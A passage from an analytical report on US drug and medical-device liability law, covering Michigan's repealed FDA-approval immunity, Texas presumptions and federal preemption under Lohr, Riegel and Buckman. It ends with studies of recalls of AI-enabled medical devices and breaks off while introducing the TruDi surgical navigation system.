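The two subsections also differ in which risks they cover. Subsection (4) helps a maker only if the standard or approval concerned the aspect of the product that caused the harm. Under subsection (5), the FDA's approval of the drug was enough, so the immunity extended to every side effect, including those that no trial had detected.

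### What happened to Vioxx patients

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after the company's own research showed that the drug doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, according to Corporations and Health Watch's *Michigan Court Rules State Cannot Sue Merck to Recover Vioxx Costs* (2011).

Suppose two men took Vioxx in 2003 and had heart attacks, one in Toledo, Ohio, and the other in nearby Monroe, Michigan. The man in Toledo could sue Merck for failing to warn him, but the man in Monroe could not, because the FDA had approved the drug and his bottle carried the approved label. Merck withdrew the drug a year later, but that didn't help him, because the exception for withdrawn drugs required an FDA order and covered only sales after that order.

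Merck agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion, without admitting fault, to end lawsuits on behalf of 47,000 plaintiffs (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault*, 2007). That is about $100,000 each if all of them qualified. The man in Toledo would have been far from certain of winning at trial. Merck had won 11 of the 16 cases decided by then, largely because it is hard to prove what caused one person's heart attack (Los Angeles Times, *Vioxx deal may cause pain*). Michigan's law denied its residents the chance to try to win such a case, and the bargaining power that chance would have given them.

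Some Michigan patients could still be compensated. More than 1,000 had sued in New Jersey, Merck's home state, where a judge declined to throw out their cases. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that they could join the settlement if they had filed before Merck announced it. They had little choice but to accept, because New Jersey's supreme court had ruled 5–2 earlier that year, in a case about the acne drug Accutane, that Michigan's immunity still applied when Michigan residents sued in New Jersey.

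The immunity also applied to lawsuits by the state. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck for about $20 million that Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, had spent on Vioxx. He alleged that Merck had misrepresented the drug's safety. Although this claim was about fraud and lost money rather than injury, an appeals court ruled 2–1 in March 2011 that the drug law barred it. White (2011) reported in *State Supreme Court turns down Vioxx appeal* that the state's supreme court declined by 4–3 to hear an appeal.

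The same thing happened with later drugs. Michigan patients dropped out of the litigation over Risperdal, an antipsychotic that caused some male patients to grow breasts, and a federal court dismissed 197 cases over heartburn drugs in 2022. In 2020 judges used the immunity to dismiss claims by the state and Monroe County against opioid distributors. Michigan still got a share of national opioid settlements. The State of Michigan's *Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023) puts that share at nearly $800 million but says the law made the money harder to obtain.

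### Why the fraud exception rarely helped

Under the statute, a patient could defeat the immunity by proving that the maker had intentionally withheld information from the FDA and that the agency would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. This was already difficult to prove, and federal preemption then made it nearly impossible.

In *Buckman* (2001), patients with orthopaedic bone screws claimed that a company had misled the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The US Supreme Court held that federal law displaced such claims. It reasoned that punishing fraud on the FDA was the agency's own job, and that companies afraid of state juries would send it large amounts of unnecessary paperwork. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, applied the same reasoning to Michigan's fraud exception and held that a patient could use it only if the FDA itself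 had found fraud.

The Second Circuit, in New York, disagreed two years later. It distinguished suing a company for deceiving the FDA from suing over an injury, where the deception comes up only in answer to the company's defence. The Supreme Court took that case and split 4–4 in 2008, leaving the disagreement in place, and most courts have since followed the Sixth Circuit. The US government had backed the drug makers. During the argument, Justice Ginsburg objected that striking out the exception while preserving the immunity would let the companies "keep the sweet and get rid of the bitter", as McGuireWoods recorded. Her point was that Michigan's legislature had enacted the two together as a bargain.

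The Sixth Circuit's *Marsh v. Genentech* (2012) most clearly shows the law's effect on dangers that emerge after approval. The FDA approved Raptiva, a psoriasis drug that suppresses part of the immune system, in 2003. Genentech withdrew it in 2009 after reports of serious side effects, including a rare brain infection. Vicki Marsh, who had started taking it in 2004, developed viral meningitis and a collapsed lung. She argued that Genentech had promised in its application to keep sending the FDA new safety information, and had stopped complying with the approval by failing to do so. She did not rely on the fraud exception.

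The court rejected this for two reasons. First, the statute required the drug and its label to match the approval, and Marsh hadn't alleged that her doses were contaminated or wrongly labelled. Second, a claim that a company withheld safety reports from the FDA was so close to a claim of fraud on the agency that federal law displaced it too. As a result, a Michigan patient could not defeat the immunity by showing that the maker had failed to report new dangers, unless the FDA had first made a finding against the maker.

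### The arguments over the law

Supporters of the 1995 act that created the immunity argued that lawsuits discouraged research, held back newer and safer drugs and pushed up insurance premiums, according to the Senate Fiscal Agency. Opponents of repeal in 2023 emphasised the quality of the FDA's review, which covers tests on animals and then on patients, and continues with monitoring after approval. A good argument for deferring to the FDA is that it weighs a drug's benefits and harms across all patients, while a jury sees one patient whom the drug may have harmed and none of those it helped. With a clear rule, a company also knows in advance what it must do to avoid liability.

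But this argument works only for risks that the FDA has weighed. If a danger appears after approval, a court may have no expert judgement to defer to. Witnesses told Michigan's senate that FDA officials had for decades regarded lawsuits as a separate layer of protection, partly because the suits alert the agency to new side effects. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which let a patient sue over a drug label the FDA had approved. The Court reasoned that a drug maker remains responsible for updating its label when it learns of new risks.

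There is little evidence on whether the law delivered its promised benefits. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the act aimed to attract the biomedical industry, and a plaintiffs' lawyer told the station that drugs had become neither safer nor cheaper and that no manufacturing had arrived. She had an interest in saying so and offered no data. The Senate Fiscal Agency gives no figures on prices, supply or jobs either. It expects about 250 product liability cases of all kinds a year in Michigan, of which a small but unknown number might concern drugs. With so few cases, and companies selling the same drugs across the country, a noticeable effect on Michigan's prices would be surprising. Michigan was the only state with this rule for almost 28 years, so a comparison with its neighbours could have tested whether the law brought these benefits, but the agency's account of the debate mentions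 no such comparison.

### Repeal, and the injuries it left behind

The repeal passed the state senate by 30 votes to 8 and the house by 79 to 30 (MichiganVotes, *2023 Senate Bill 410 / Public Act 285*, 2023). Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it in December 2023, and it took effect on 13 February 2024.

Opponents had suggested replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug is safe, and they more or less got one. The Michigan Legislature's current *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* no longer contains subsection (5), but subsection (4) remains and now also applies to drugs. Knutson and Sweet (2024), two lawyers who defend drug companies, noted when the repeal took effect that no court had yet tested the presumption on an FDA-approved product.

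The presumption's value to drug companies depends on what rebuts it, which the statute doesn't specify. If proof of the defect is enough, the presumption adds almost nothing, like the rebuttable presumption of no defect in the insulin case. The man in Monroe could at least offer Merck's research as evidence, but subsection (3) might still limit him, because it restricts the use of knowledge gained after an injury. Under its wording, a court could admit a study finished after his heart attack only to show that precautions had been feasible or to discredit a witness.

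The repeal didn't help people with earlier injuries. Knutson and Sweet argued that Michigan courts apply a new statute only to future events unless the legislature provides otherwise, and that applying the repeal to past injuries would impose a duty on drug makers that didn't exist when the injury happened. In October 2024, a federal judge in Illinois reached the same result in a Michigan woman's suit over Tepezza, a drug whose maker had its headquarters in Illinois. The judge applied the Michigan law in force when she was injured and dismissed her case. *Michigan Repeal Of Product Liability Protection Is Not Retroactive* (2024), from Reed Smith, a firm that openly likes the old law, urged defendants to keep using it in pending cases.

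Michigan gives injured people three years to sue, counted from the wrong itself, even if they discover the cause later. The time to sue over most injuries from before the repeal will therefore expire by February 2027. The deadline is also a serious obstacle when a risk appears late, because a patient who learns in the fourth year that a drug caused an illness cannot sue, whatever the law presumes about the drug.

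### Texas: rebuttable, but by what?

Texas has two presumptions that are rebuttable by name. The first, section 82.007 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code, covers claims that a drug came with inadequate warnings. If the FDA approved the warnings, the court presumes that the maker is not liable. The text on FindLaw lists five ways to rebut this:

- the maker withheld or misrepresented required information to the FDA
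- it sold the drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market
- it promoted the drug for an unapproved use that caused the injury
- the defendant prescribed the drug for such a use
- bribery led the FDA to approve inadequate warnings.

New evidence that the approved warning is inadequate is not one of the five ways to rebut Texas's presumption. Federal preemption has also weakened the first of the five, which applies when a drug's maker withheld information from the FDA. In the Fifth Circuit's *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2012), the family of a man who died of a rare skin disease after taking the painkiller Motrin argued that its maker had done this. The court followed the Sixth Circuit's approach to Michigan's law and required that the FDA itself had found fraud. The FDA had looked into a similar allegation and found no evidence for it. Texas's presumption is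 still narrower than Michigan's old immunity because it doesn't cover claims about a drug's design, but the two have nearly the same effect on a patient who claims that the maker failed to warn of a late-appearing risk.

The second presumption, section 82.008, covers product designs that comply with mandatory federal safety standards. It applies only if the standard governed the risk that caused the harm. Kia failed this test in a 2014 case about an airbag that did not inflate, allegedly because of faulty wiring, since the federal standard measured only how well airbags protect people when they inflate. When the presumption applies, the claimant can rebut it by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the maker withheld relevant information from the government.

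Showing that a federal standard is inadequate is hard, as the Supreme Court of Texas's June 2024 decision in *American Honda Motor Co. v. Milburn* shows. Sarah Milburn, aged 23, was riding in the middle back seat of a Honda minivan. The seat's belt hung from the ceiling and had to latch at both hips, but nobody had attached the right-hand side, so the belt crossed her chest but not her lap. In a crash, it caught her neck and paralysed her. Her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten an unattached belt of this kind, and 50 did it wrongly. A jury found both the design and the federal standard that allowed it inadequate, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

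The supreme court reversed by 7–2, and she received nothing from Honda. Her experts had shown at most that the belt was dangerous. To show that the standard was inadequate, she needed evidence about how the federal road safety agency had reached its decision, such as proof that it had overlooked the risk of misuse. The agency had discussed that risk in 2004 and allowed the design for certain seats anyway. Her main expert on misuse hadn't read the standard. The dissenting justices thought the same evidence could prove both points, since a presumption might serve only to impress on the jury that compliance matters. The majority replied that this would leave the presumption with no effect. That is correct, but the majority's approach requires an injured passenger to prove that a federal rulemaking was flawed.

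The court accepted that new technology, studies or injury reports might show that a standard had become inadequate by the time the maker built the product. Reports that arrive after that may not count, although they are usually how people discover risks that take time to appear. For software that its maker keeps updating, a court would first have to decide when the maker "built" it.

Ten other states, including Michigan, have similar presumptions for products that meet government standards. By the court's count, only two of them specify what rebuts the presumption. Oklahoma copies Texas's rule, while Kansas requires the claimant to prove that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. Milburn's evidence would have addressed that question about the product and its seller much more directly.

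## US medical devices: approval bars most claims, clearance does not

How a medical device reached the US market largely determines whether a patient can sue if it is faulty. If the FDA gave it full premarket approval, federal law bars most injury claims in every state. If the FDA only cleared it as equivalent to an older device, the patient can usually sue. Both results come from one sentence in a 1976 federal law, so no state can repeal it the way Michigan repealed its drug immunity.

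### The routes to market

Congress took up device safety after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s, turned out to cause serious infections and some deaths. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sort devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III.

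A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective by submitting clinical trial results and a full account of the design, manufacturing process and label. Horvath, in *Medical Device Dangers* (2026), puts a typical application at several thousand pages. The FDA weighs harm against benefit, so it can approve a high-risk device. Under a related procedure, it approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts although fewer than half of the children who used it survived. After approval, the manufacturer must file a supplement to the original application and get the FDA's permission before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

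For 510(k) clearance, the FDA asks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Congress created this route to protect competition. The 1976 act let older devices stay on the market without a review, and their makers would have had that market to themselves if every rival had needed full approval. But a manufacturer can now compare its device with one the FDA cleared last year, which was cleared as equivalent to an earlier one, and the latest device in such a chain may have little in common with the first. Only 10 to 15 per cent of 510(k) submissions included data from clinical trials, according to a 2006 government report that Horvath cites.

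A third route, de novo classification, is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent. The FDA decides whether its general rules, usually with "special controls" written for the new type of device, are enough to make such devices reasonably safe.

Horvath counted the FDA's decisions on each route from 1976 to July 2025. The last column of the table gives the courts' position.

| Route | What the FDA has to decide | Decisions | Injury claims under state law |
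|---|---|---|---|
| Original premarket approval | Is the device reasonably safe and effective? | 1,400 | Mostly barred |
| Supplement to an approval | Is the changed device still reasonably safe and effective? | 53,165 | Mostly barred |
| 510(k) clearance | Is the device equivalent to one already sold? | 172,006 | Mostly allowed |
| De novo classification | Can general rules and special controls make this new type reasonably safe? | 451 | Courts disagree |

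### Lohr: clearance imposes no design

All this depends on section 360k(a) in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices*, which forbids a state to impose on a device any requirement that relates to safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device. A court therefore first looks for a federal requirement that applies to the device. If it finds one, it compares that requirement with the duty the patient's claim would enforce.

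The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) mainly on the first step. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the pacemaker's signal to the heart. Medtronic had obtained 510(k) clearance for this model of lead in 1982. When Lohr sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that the clearance amounted to a federal design requirement, because the FDA could take the lead off the market if the company changed the design.

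The Court disagreed, because the FDA had compared the lead with leads sold before 1976 and had never formally reviewed the safety of the design. It therefore had not required Medtronic to use that design or any other. A 510(k) review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that implying otherwise would break the law on labelling. Makers of pacemaker leads could face negligence claims before 1976, and the Court saw no sign that Congress had meant the 510(k) process to end them.

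The justices split over whether a duty that juries enforce is a "requirement" at all. Four thought that Congress had mainly meant state statutes and regulations, and that it would be perverse for a law meant to make devices safer to free a whole industry from liability for bad designs. The other five thought that ordinary negligence law imposes requirements too. Their view didn't help Medtronic in 1996, because there was no federal requirement that the design claim could conflict with, but it was decisive in the next case.

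### Riegel: approval does

In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel after a heart attack put a Medtronic balloon catheter into his coronary artery and inflated it to ten atmospheres. The label set a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as his. The catheter burst, and Riegel went on life support and had an emergency bypass. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

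This catheter had premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company. It first held that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because the FDA examines the safety of the particular device and the manufacturer must then build it with almost no departure from the approved specifications.

At the second step, the majority adopted the view of the five justices in *Lohr*. A jury that awards damages for a bad design has decided that the manufacturer had a duty to build something else. If New York demanded a catheter that was safer but less effective than the approved one, it would upset the FDA's balance whether the demand came from a regulator or a jury. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, thought the jury's demand deserved less respect, because a state regulator could at least weigh benefits against harms, while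 a jury sees only the injured patient. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims the ruling bars: strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in anything from design and testing to marketing.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result because of the statute's wording, but he disagreed with Scalia's reasons. He found no evidence that anyone in Congress in 1976 thought lawsuits were holding back new devices. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, argued that Congress wrote section 360k(a) because California and other states had begun regulating devices themselves, and it wanted one system of approval instead of several. She also pointed out that patients had been suing over FDA-approved drugs for decades. She would have let Medtronic show the jury its FDA approval as evidence of care, which is how most states treat regulatory compliance.

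### A conclusive presumption in all but name

*Riegel* decided which government may set requirements for approved devices, and it does not presume that those devices are safe. For a patient, though, the effect is close to that of a conclusive presumption. Once the manufacturer proves that the FDA approved the device in the form in which it was sold, evidence of a bad design no longer helps the patient. If the insulin app from the first section had premarket approval, its maker could admit that the engineers described the fault accurately in their message and still win, unless the message was also evidence of a breach of federal rules.

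Because this rule is federal, it is harder to change than a state presumption. A state legislature could enact a presumption that approved devices are defective, but it would not affect claims that federal law already bars. After the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, patients' lawyers argued that the decision undermined the federal bar. According to Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption*, a district court has rejected that argument because *Riegel* rests on the statute's text, not the FDA's reading of it.

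The protection also doesn't lapse when better evidence emerges. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes an early case in which the manufacturer had won approval for a new version of its device that corrected an electrical fault. The patient argued that this ended the approval of the old version. The court disagreed because only the FDA can withdraw an approval, and it must first give the manufacturer notice and a hearing. The FDA must withdraw approval if it determines that a device is unsafe as labelled, but a patient can't make that determination in the FDA's place.

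### What a patient can still claim

Section 360k(a) bars only state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. A state may therefore award damages when a manufacturer breaks both a federal requirement and a matching state duty. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. Suppose the FDA approved a catheter with a certain wall thickness, and the factory made some with thinner walls, one of which burst. The patient can sue because the thin wall breached both the approval and the state-law duty to manufacture with care. If the wall had the approved thickness and burst because that thickness was inadequate, the patient can't sue.

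Riegel made a claim of this kind. The trial court let him argue that Medtronic had not followed federal standards when it made his catheter, but later ruled for Medtronic on that claim too.

A second limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), which later disabled Michigan's fraud exception. In 1984 and 1985, the manufacturer AcroMed twice sought 510(k) clearance for a device to fix bone screws in the spine, and the FDA refused both times. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts and applied again, for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them in February 1986, and surgeons put the screws into spines. About 2,300 lawsuits followed, many alleging that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use.

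The Court barred the fraud claims because they depended entirely on federal disclosure rules, which only the FDA enforces. Justice Stevens agreed that these patients should lose, since the FDA knew about the allegations and had left the screws on the market. But he would have allowed such a claim if the FDA had found fraud and removed the product, because the lawsuit would then support the agency's decision instead of challenging it. He objected that the majority's reasoning left patients without a remedy even in that case.

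Together, the two rules leave few claims open to a patient with an approved device. Section 360k(a) bars a claim unless it alleges a breach of federal requirements, and *Buckman* bars even that claim unless it also rests on a duty that state law imposes independently.

The gap matters most for risks that emerge after approval. A manufacturer must then tell the FDA about new studies and about incidents in which its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A patient may be able to show that the manufacturer failed to report these, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether that is a parallel claim or a *Buckman* claim. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, allowed a suit alleging that Medtronic had failed to report the dangers of a pain pump, because Arizona's ordinary duty to warn could include a duty to warn the FDA. The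 Sixth Circuit's reasoning in the Raptiva case, where it treated withheld safety reports as too close to fraud on the agency, supports the opposite result. Horvath concludes that almost every suit over an approved device fails in some circuits, while in others at least some claims about warnings may succeed.

Even where the law allows a parallel claim, the patient may not know enough to make one. An American court can dismiss a claim before the manufacturer has to hand over its files, which often contain the evidence of a breach. Patients with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads, which were prone to fracture, lost in the Eighth Circuit in 2010 because they had not identified a parallel requirement. Horvath cites a count of more than 268,000 such leads implanted worldwide. The EU's directive addresses this problem by requiring disclosure once a claim is plausible, which it can do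 because European law doesn't bar the underlying claim.

Manufacturers are still winning at this early stage. Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the claims over a cochlear implant. The recommendation still needed a district judge's approval when the firm wrote.

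### De novo devices

Neither *Lohr* nor *Riegel* deals with the de novo route, and it does not clearly fall under either decision. The FDA examines safety, as it does for premarket approval, but then writes special controls for a whole type of device. These may be too general to count as requirements for the particular device that caused the injury.

In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (July 2024), a federal court in Louisiana held that section 360k(a) barred a patient from challenging the safety of a Class II device that the FDA had authorised through de novo classification. Tauber (2024), a lawyer who writes for a defence-side blog, reports that this was the first ruling to bar claims over a de novo device. Tauber sees it as part of a welcome rethinking, along with a 2019 Utah decision that special controls could bar design and manufacturing claims even over a device with 510(k) clearance.

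Another court reached the opposite result in *Desch*, according to FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process*. The judge found that the device's special controls reflected generic concerns about device regulation and didn't require anything specific of this product, so the claims could proceed.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if courts read each control separately. A control that requires a glucose sensor's error to stay below a stated percentage is a specific requirement, and a jury that demanded a smaller error would be adding to it. But if a control only requires the manufacturer to "test the software", nearly every design choice is left open, and a patient can challenge one of them without contradicting the FDA. A manufacturer's protection against each claim would then depend on how the FDA worded the relevant control, so manufacturers might welcome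 stricter controls.

### Cleared devices in court

Federal law bars fewer claims over 510(k)-cleared devices than over approved ones, but some state courts have restricted these claims in another way. In 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US tort law, adopted strict liability for defective products. Its comment k made an exception for some products that are useful but can't be made safe, such as the rabies vaccine. Horvath's study of the case law finds that courts have increasingly applied comment k to medical devices, often to all of them. Patients in those courts generally have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, even if the device was never tested in a clinical trial. Horvath objects that neither statute nor precedent required courts to do this.

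A manufacturer that can't block the claim will often want to tell the jury that the FDA cleared its device, and courts differ on whether it may. In 2016 the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that kept clearance out of a trial over C. R. Bard's pelvic mesh. The court reasoned that clearance revealed little about safety and that explaining the process would have turned into a trial within the trial. In 2018 a federal judge in Arizona let a jury hear about the clearance of Bard's blood-clot filters, and the jury still awarded the patient $3.6 million.

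The case for exclusion comes from *Lohr*. If the FDA looked at equivalence and not at safety, a jury may give its decision far more weight than it deserves. It is also odd for a company to tell jurors that the FDA passed its device when the FDA had forbidden the company to imply this to customers.

Manufacturers answer that *Lohr* describes an outdated process. The FDA cleared Lohr's lead in 1982, and Congress amended the statute in 1990. If a new device differs technologically from the older one, the FDA can now require data, including clinical data, showing that the new device is as safe and effective. Jurors who hear nothing about this review may assume that the company avoided regulation altogether. And if patients may use breaches of FDA rules against a manufacturer, it seems unfair to hide its compliance.

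This argument is good for devices where the FDA demanded a clinical trial and studied the results, because "equivalence, not safety" poorly describes that review. It is weak for clearance in general, because most submissions contain no clinical data, and proof that a device is as safe as an older one means little if nobody tested the older one. The Supreme Court also repeated *Lohr*'s description in *Riegel*, eighteen years after the amendment. A judge could look at what the FDA examined and admit the clearance only if the agency had considered the risk that injured the patient. Michigan's presumption for products in general already has a similar condition.

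### What manufacturers did with the immunity

*Riegel* also let researchers test what happens when the law removes liability. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) examined whether manufacturers took advantage of the ruling. Immunity is worth most to a company whose products are likely to injure people, so if liability had been holding companies back, the ruling should have affected risky products most. Gentry and McMichael therefore compared the change in approvals after *Riegel* for high-risk product categories with the change for low-risk categories. A recession or a larger FDA budget might raise or lower all approvals, but if it affected both groups equally, it would not alter the difference between them.

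Approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones. Gentry and McMichael read this as evidence that companies respond to the risk of being sued. They also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with medical devices, in ways consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. Riegel's case suggests how that could happen. His doctor had exceeded the pressure limit on the label, and when a patient can't sue the manufacturer, the doctor is the obvious remaining defendant.

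The study is good evidence that immunity changes behaviour, but much weaker evidence on whether the change was bad, because it counts approvals rather than how many patients the additional devices injured or helped. An extra approval in a high-risk category could be a dangerous device that fear of lawsuits would have kept off the market, or a heart pump that saves more people than it harms. The comparison also assumes that nothing else in those years affected high-risk products differently from low-risk ones. *Riegel* changed the law less than its reputation suggests. The Second Circuit had already ruled against the Riegels, and the Sixth Circuit had dismissed similar claims in 2005, so some manufacturers may have behaved as if they were immune before 2008. That would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of removing liability completely.

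Evidence from an increase in liability gives some support to the other side. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo examined a sudden rise in the legal risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. This is probably because suppliers could stop selling to implant makers, who couldn't easily replace the material, and keep selling it to everyone else.

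In both studies, liability affects which devices reach patients. Galasso and Luo's result supports protecting suppliers of general-purpose components, who have little control over the final product. It less strongly supports protecting the company that designed the implant, which has that control and which *Riegel* protects.

### What the jury sees and what the FDA knew

Scalia's point about juries is the best argument for *Riegel*, because repeated verdicts for injured patients could drive a useful device off the market.

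The reply, as with Michigan's drug immunity, is that the FDA can weigh only what it knows on the day of approval. Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel who made the same point about devices in 1997. In a footnote, she argued that the majority had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

Defenders of the ruling can answer that the FDA keeps receiving reports after approval and can order a recall or withdraw its approval, taking all patients into account. They can also argue from the text that an approved design remains a federal requirement until the FDA changes it, and that section 360k(a) makes no exception for new evidence. The textual argument is hard to fault, and the Sprint Fidelis patients lost even though the fractures came to light after approval. The policy argument is less persuasive because it relies on the FDA acting promptly on information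 that comes largely from the manufacturer. A recall also does not compensate patients who are already injured, and Congress provided no federal claim for damages to replace the state claims that *Riegel* bars.

Scalia's argument is weakest for devices that have changed since their trials. Horvath found that supplements account for more than 97 per cent of premarket approval decisions, and that fewer than 1 per cent of supplements used the one route that routinely requires substantial clinical data. Changes to a device's software usually need only laboratory testing. In an earlier study, he found that high-risk devices approved since late 2002 had been modified an average of 12 times, and one had been modified 291 times. Each modified version keeps the full protection of *Riegel*, although the trials that justified the original approval may have tested a rather different device.

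## AI-enabled medical devices after they reach patients

The FDA cleared most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States because it found each one equivalent to an older product. Researchers have begun to study how these devices perform in patient care, and their results bear on whether a law could reasonably presume that a cleared device is safe.

The September 2026 update of the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices has 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. The guide attributes 1,553 (96.2 per cent) to 510(k) clearance, 40 to de novo classification and 21 to premarket approval, the only one of these routes that clearly bars most injury claims. The FDA warns that its list is incomplete. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty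 years of FDA AI device approvals* found the same 510(k) share at the end of 2025 (1,376 of 1,430).

Very few of these devices have evidence that patients do better with them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device on the list in December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from its start, and only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The other devices may still have been tested, because makers also test their software on stored scans, and those tests often don't appear in a trial registry.

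### What the recall studies found

Two studies have followed AI devices from authorisation to recall, both using the FDA's list as it stood in 2024. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the list to the FDA's recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added reports of problems from the United States and 18 European countries.

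Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026) explains that under US rules the term "recall" includes repairing, adjusting or relabelling a device where it is. A software recall may therefore be a patch, with nothing taken off the market.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time to recall | 43.4% of recalls came within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days |
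| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182 recalls) | Use that differed from what the maker expected (12 of 43 recalled devices) |
| Link with clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

The 60 devices in the first study account for 182 recalls because the researchers counted each pairing of a recall notice and a device separately.

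Lee and colleagues remark that 43.4 per cent is about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes this as twice the recall rate of similar devices. But the comparison measures how early recalls happen, not how many devices are recalled. It also relies on a study covering 2008 to 2017. Many AI devices are new, which raises the share of early recalls, because a device cleared in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its third year by November 2024.

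The study's survival estimates allow for this and still show that recalls are most likely in the first year. About 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in that year, another 3.1 per cent in the next two years and 1.7 per cent in the two after that. About 92 per cent of cleared AI devices therefore went five years without a recall. If "no recall" means "no serious fault", this is the best figure a legislature could cite for presuming these devices safe on grounds of probability.

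The evidence on clinical validation is less clear than the odds ratio of 2.8 suggests. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one, but the difference shrank after adjustment for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, with wide and overlapping margins of error. For devices with no information on whether a study existed, the adjusted risk was 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 included no difference.

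Adjusting for problem reports may hide part of a real effect, though, if poor testing lets through faults that produce those reports and the reports lead to recalls. Missing validation probably raises the risk of recall, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. It is a poor predictor for a single device, since more than nine in ten devices without a validation study had no recall.

The studies also do not show how often the AI itself was at fault. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of these combined devices, compared with 2.1 per cent of software sold on its own. Lee and colleagues list 27 recalls for physical or biochemical hazards, which a model's mistakes are unlikely to have caused.

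### Recalls as a sign of working surveillance

A defender of the current system can reply that recalls are a good sign, because someone noticed a fault and the maker corrected it. On this view, devices that nobody checks are the real concern.

Makers recalled 8 of the 16 devices that had problem reports in both the American and European databases, but only 22 of the 826 with reports in neither. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. The reason could equally be that more hospitals use their products, so more people can notice faults.

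The reply is less convincing on speed. Broader testing before release could often have found a fault that appears within months. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The 22 recalled devices with no earlier report in either database make up half of all the recalled devices in the second study, and no warning visible to the public prompted their recalls.

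Neither study can settle the matter, because neither includes a matched group of devices without AI. A better study would pair each AI device with a conventional one of the same type, year, route to market and company size, and count recalls per thousand uses. It would also separate AI failures from other device failures.

Even that would show only whether AI devices are recalled more often, which could mean that they have more faults or that they get closer attention. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find errors without waiting for reports, for example by having specialists re-examine a random sample of cases from both groups. If the AI devices had more recalls but no more errors, the defenders would be right, but if they also had more errors, the recalls would suggest that regulators are clearing faulty devices.

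### The TruDi Navigation System

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software, about three years after TruDi went on the market. The new features identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

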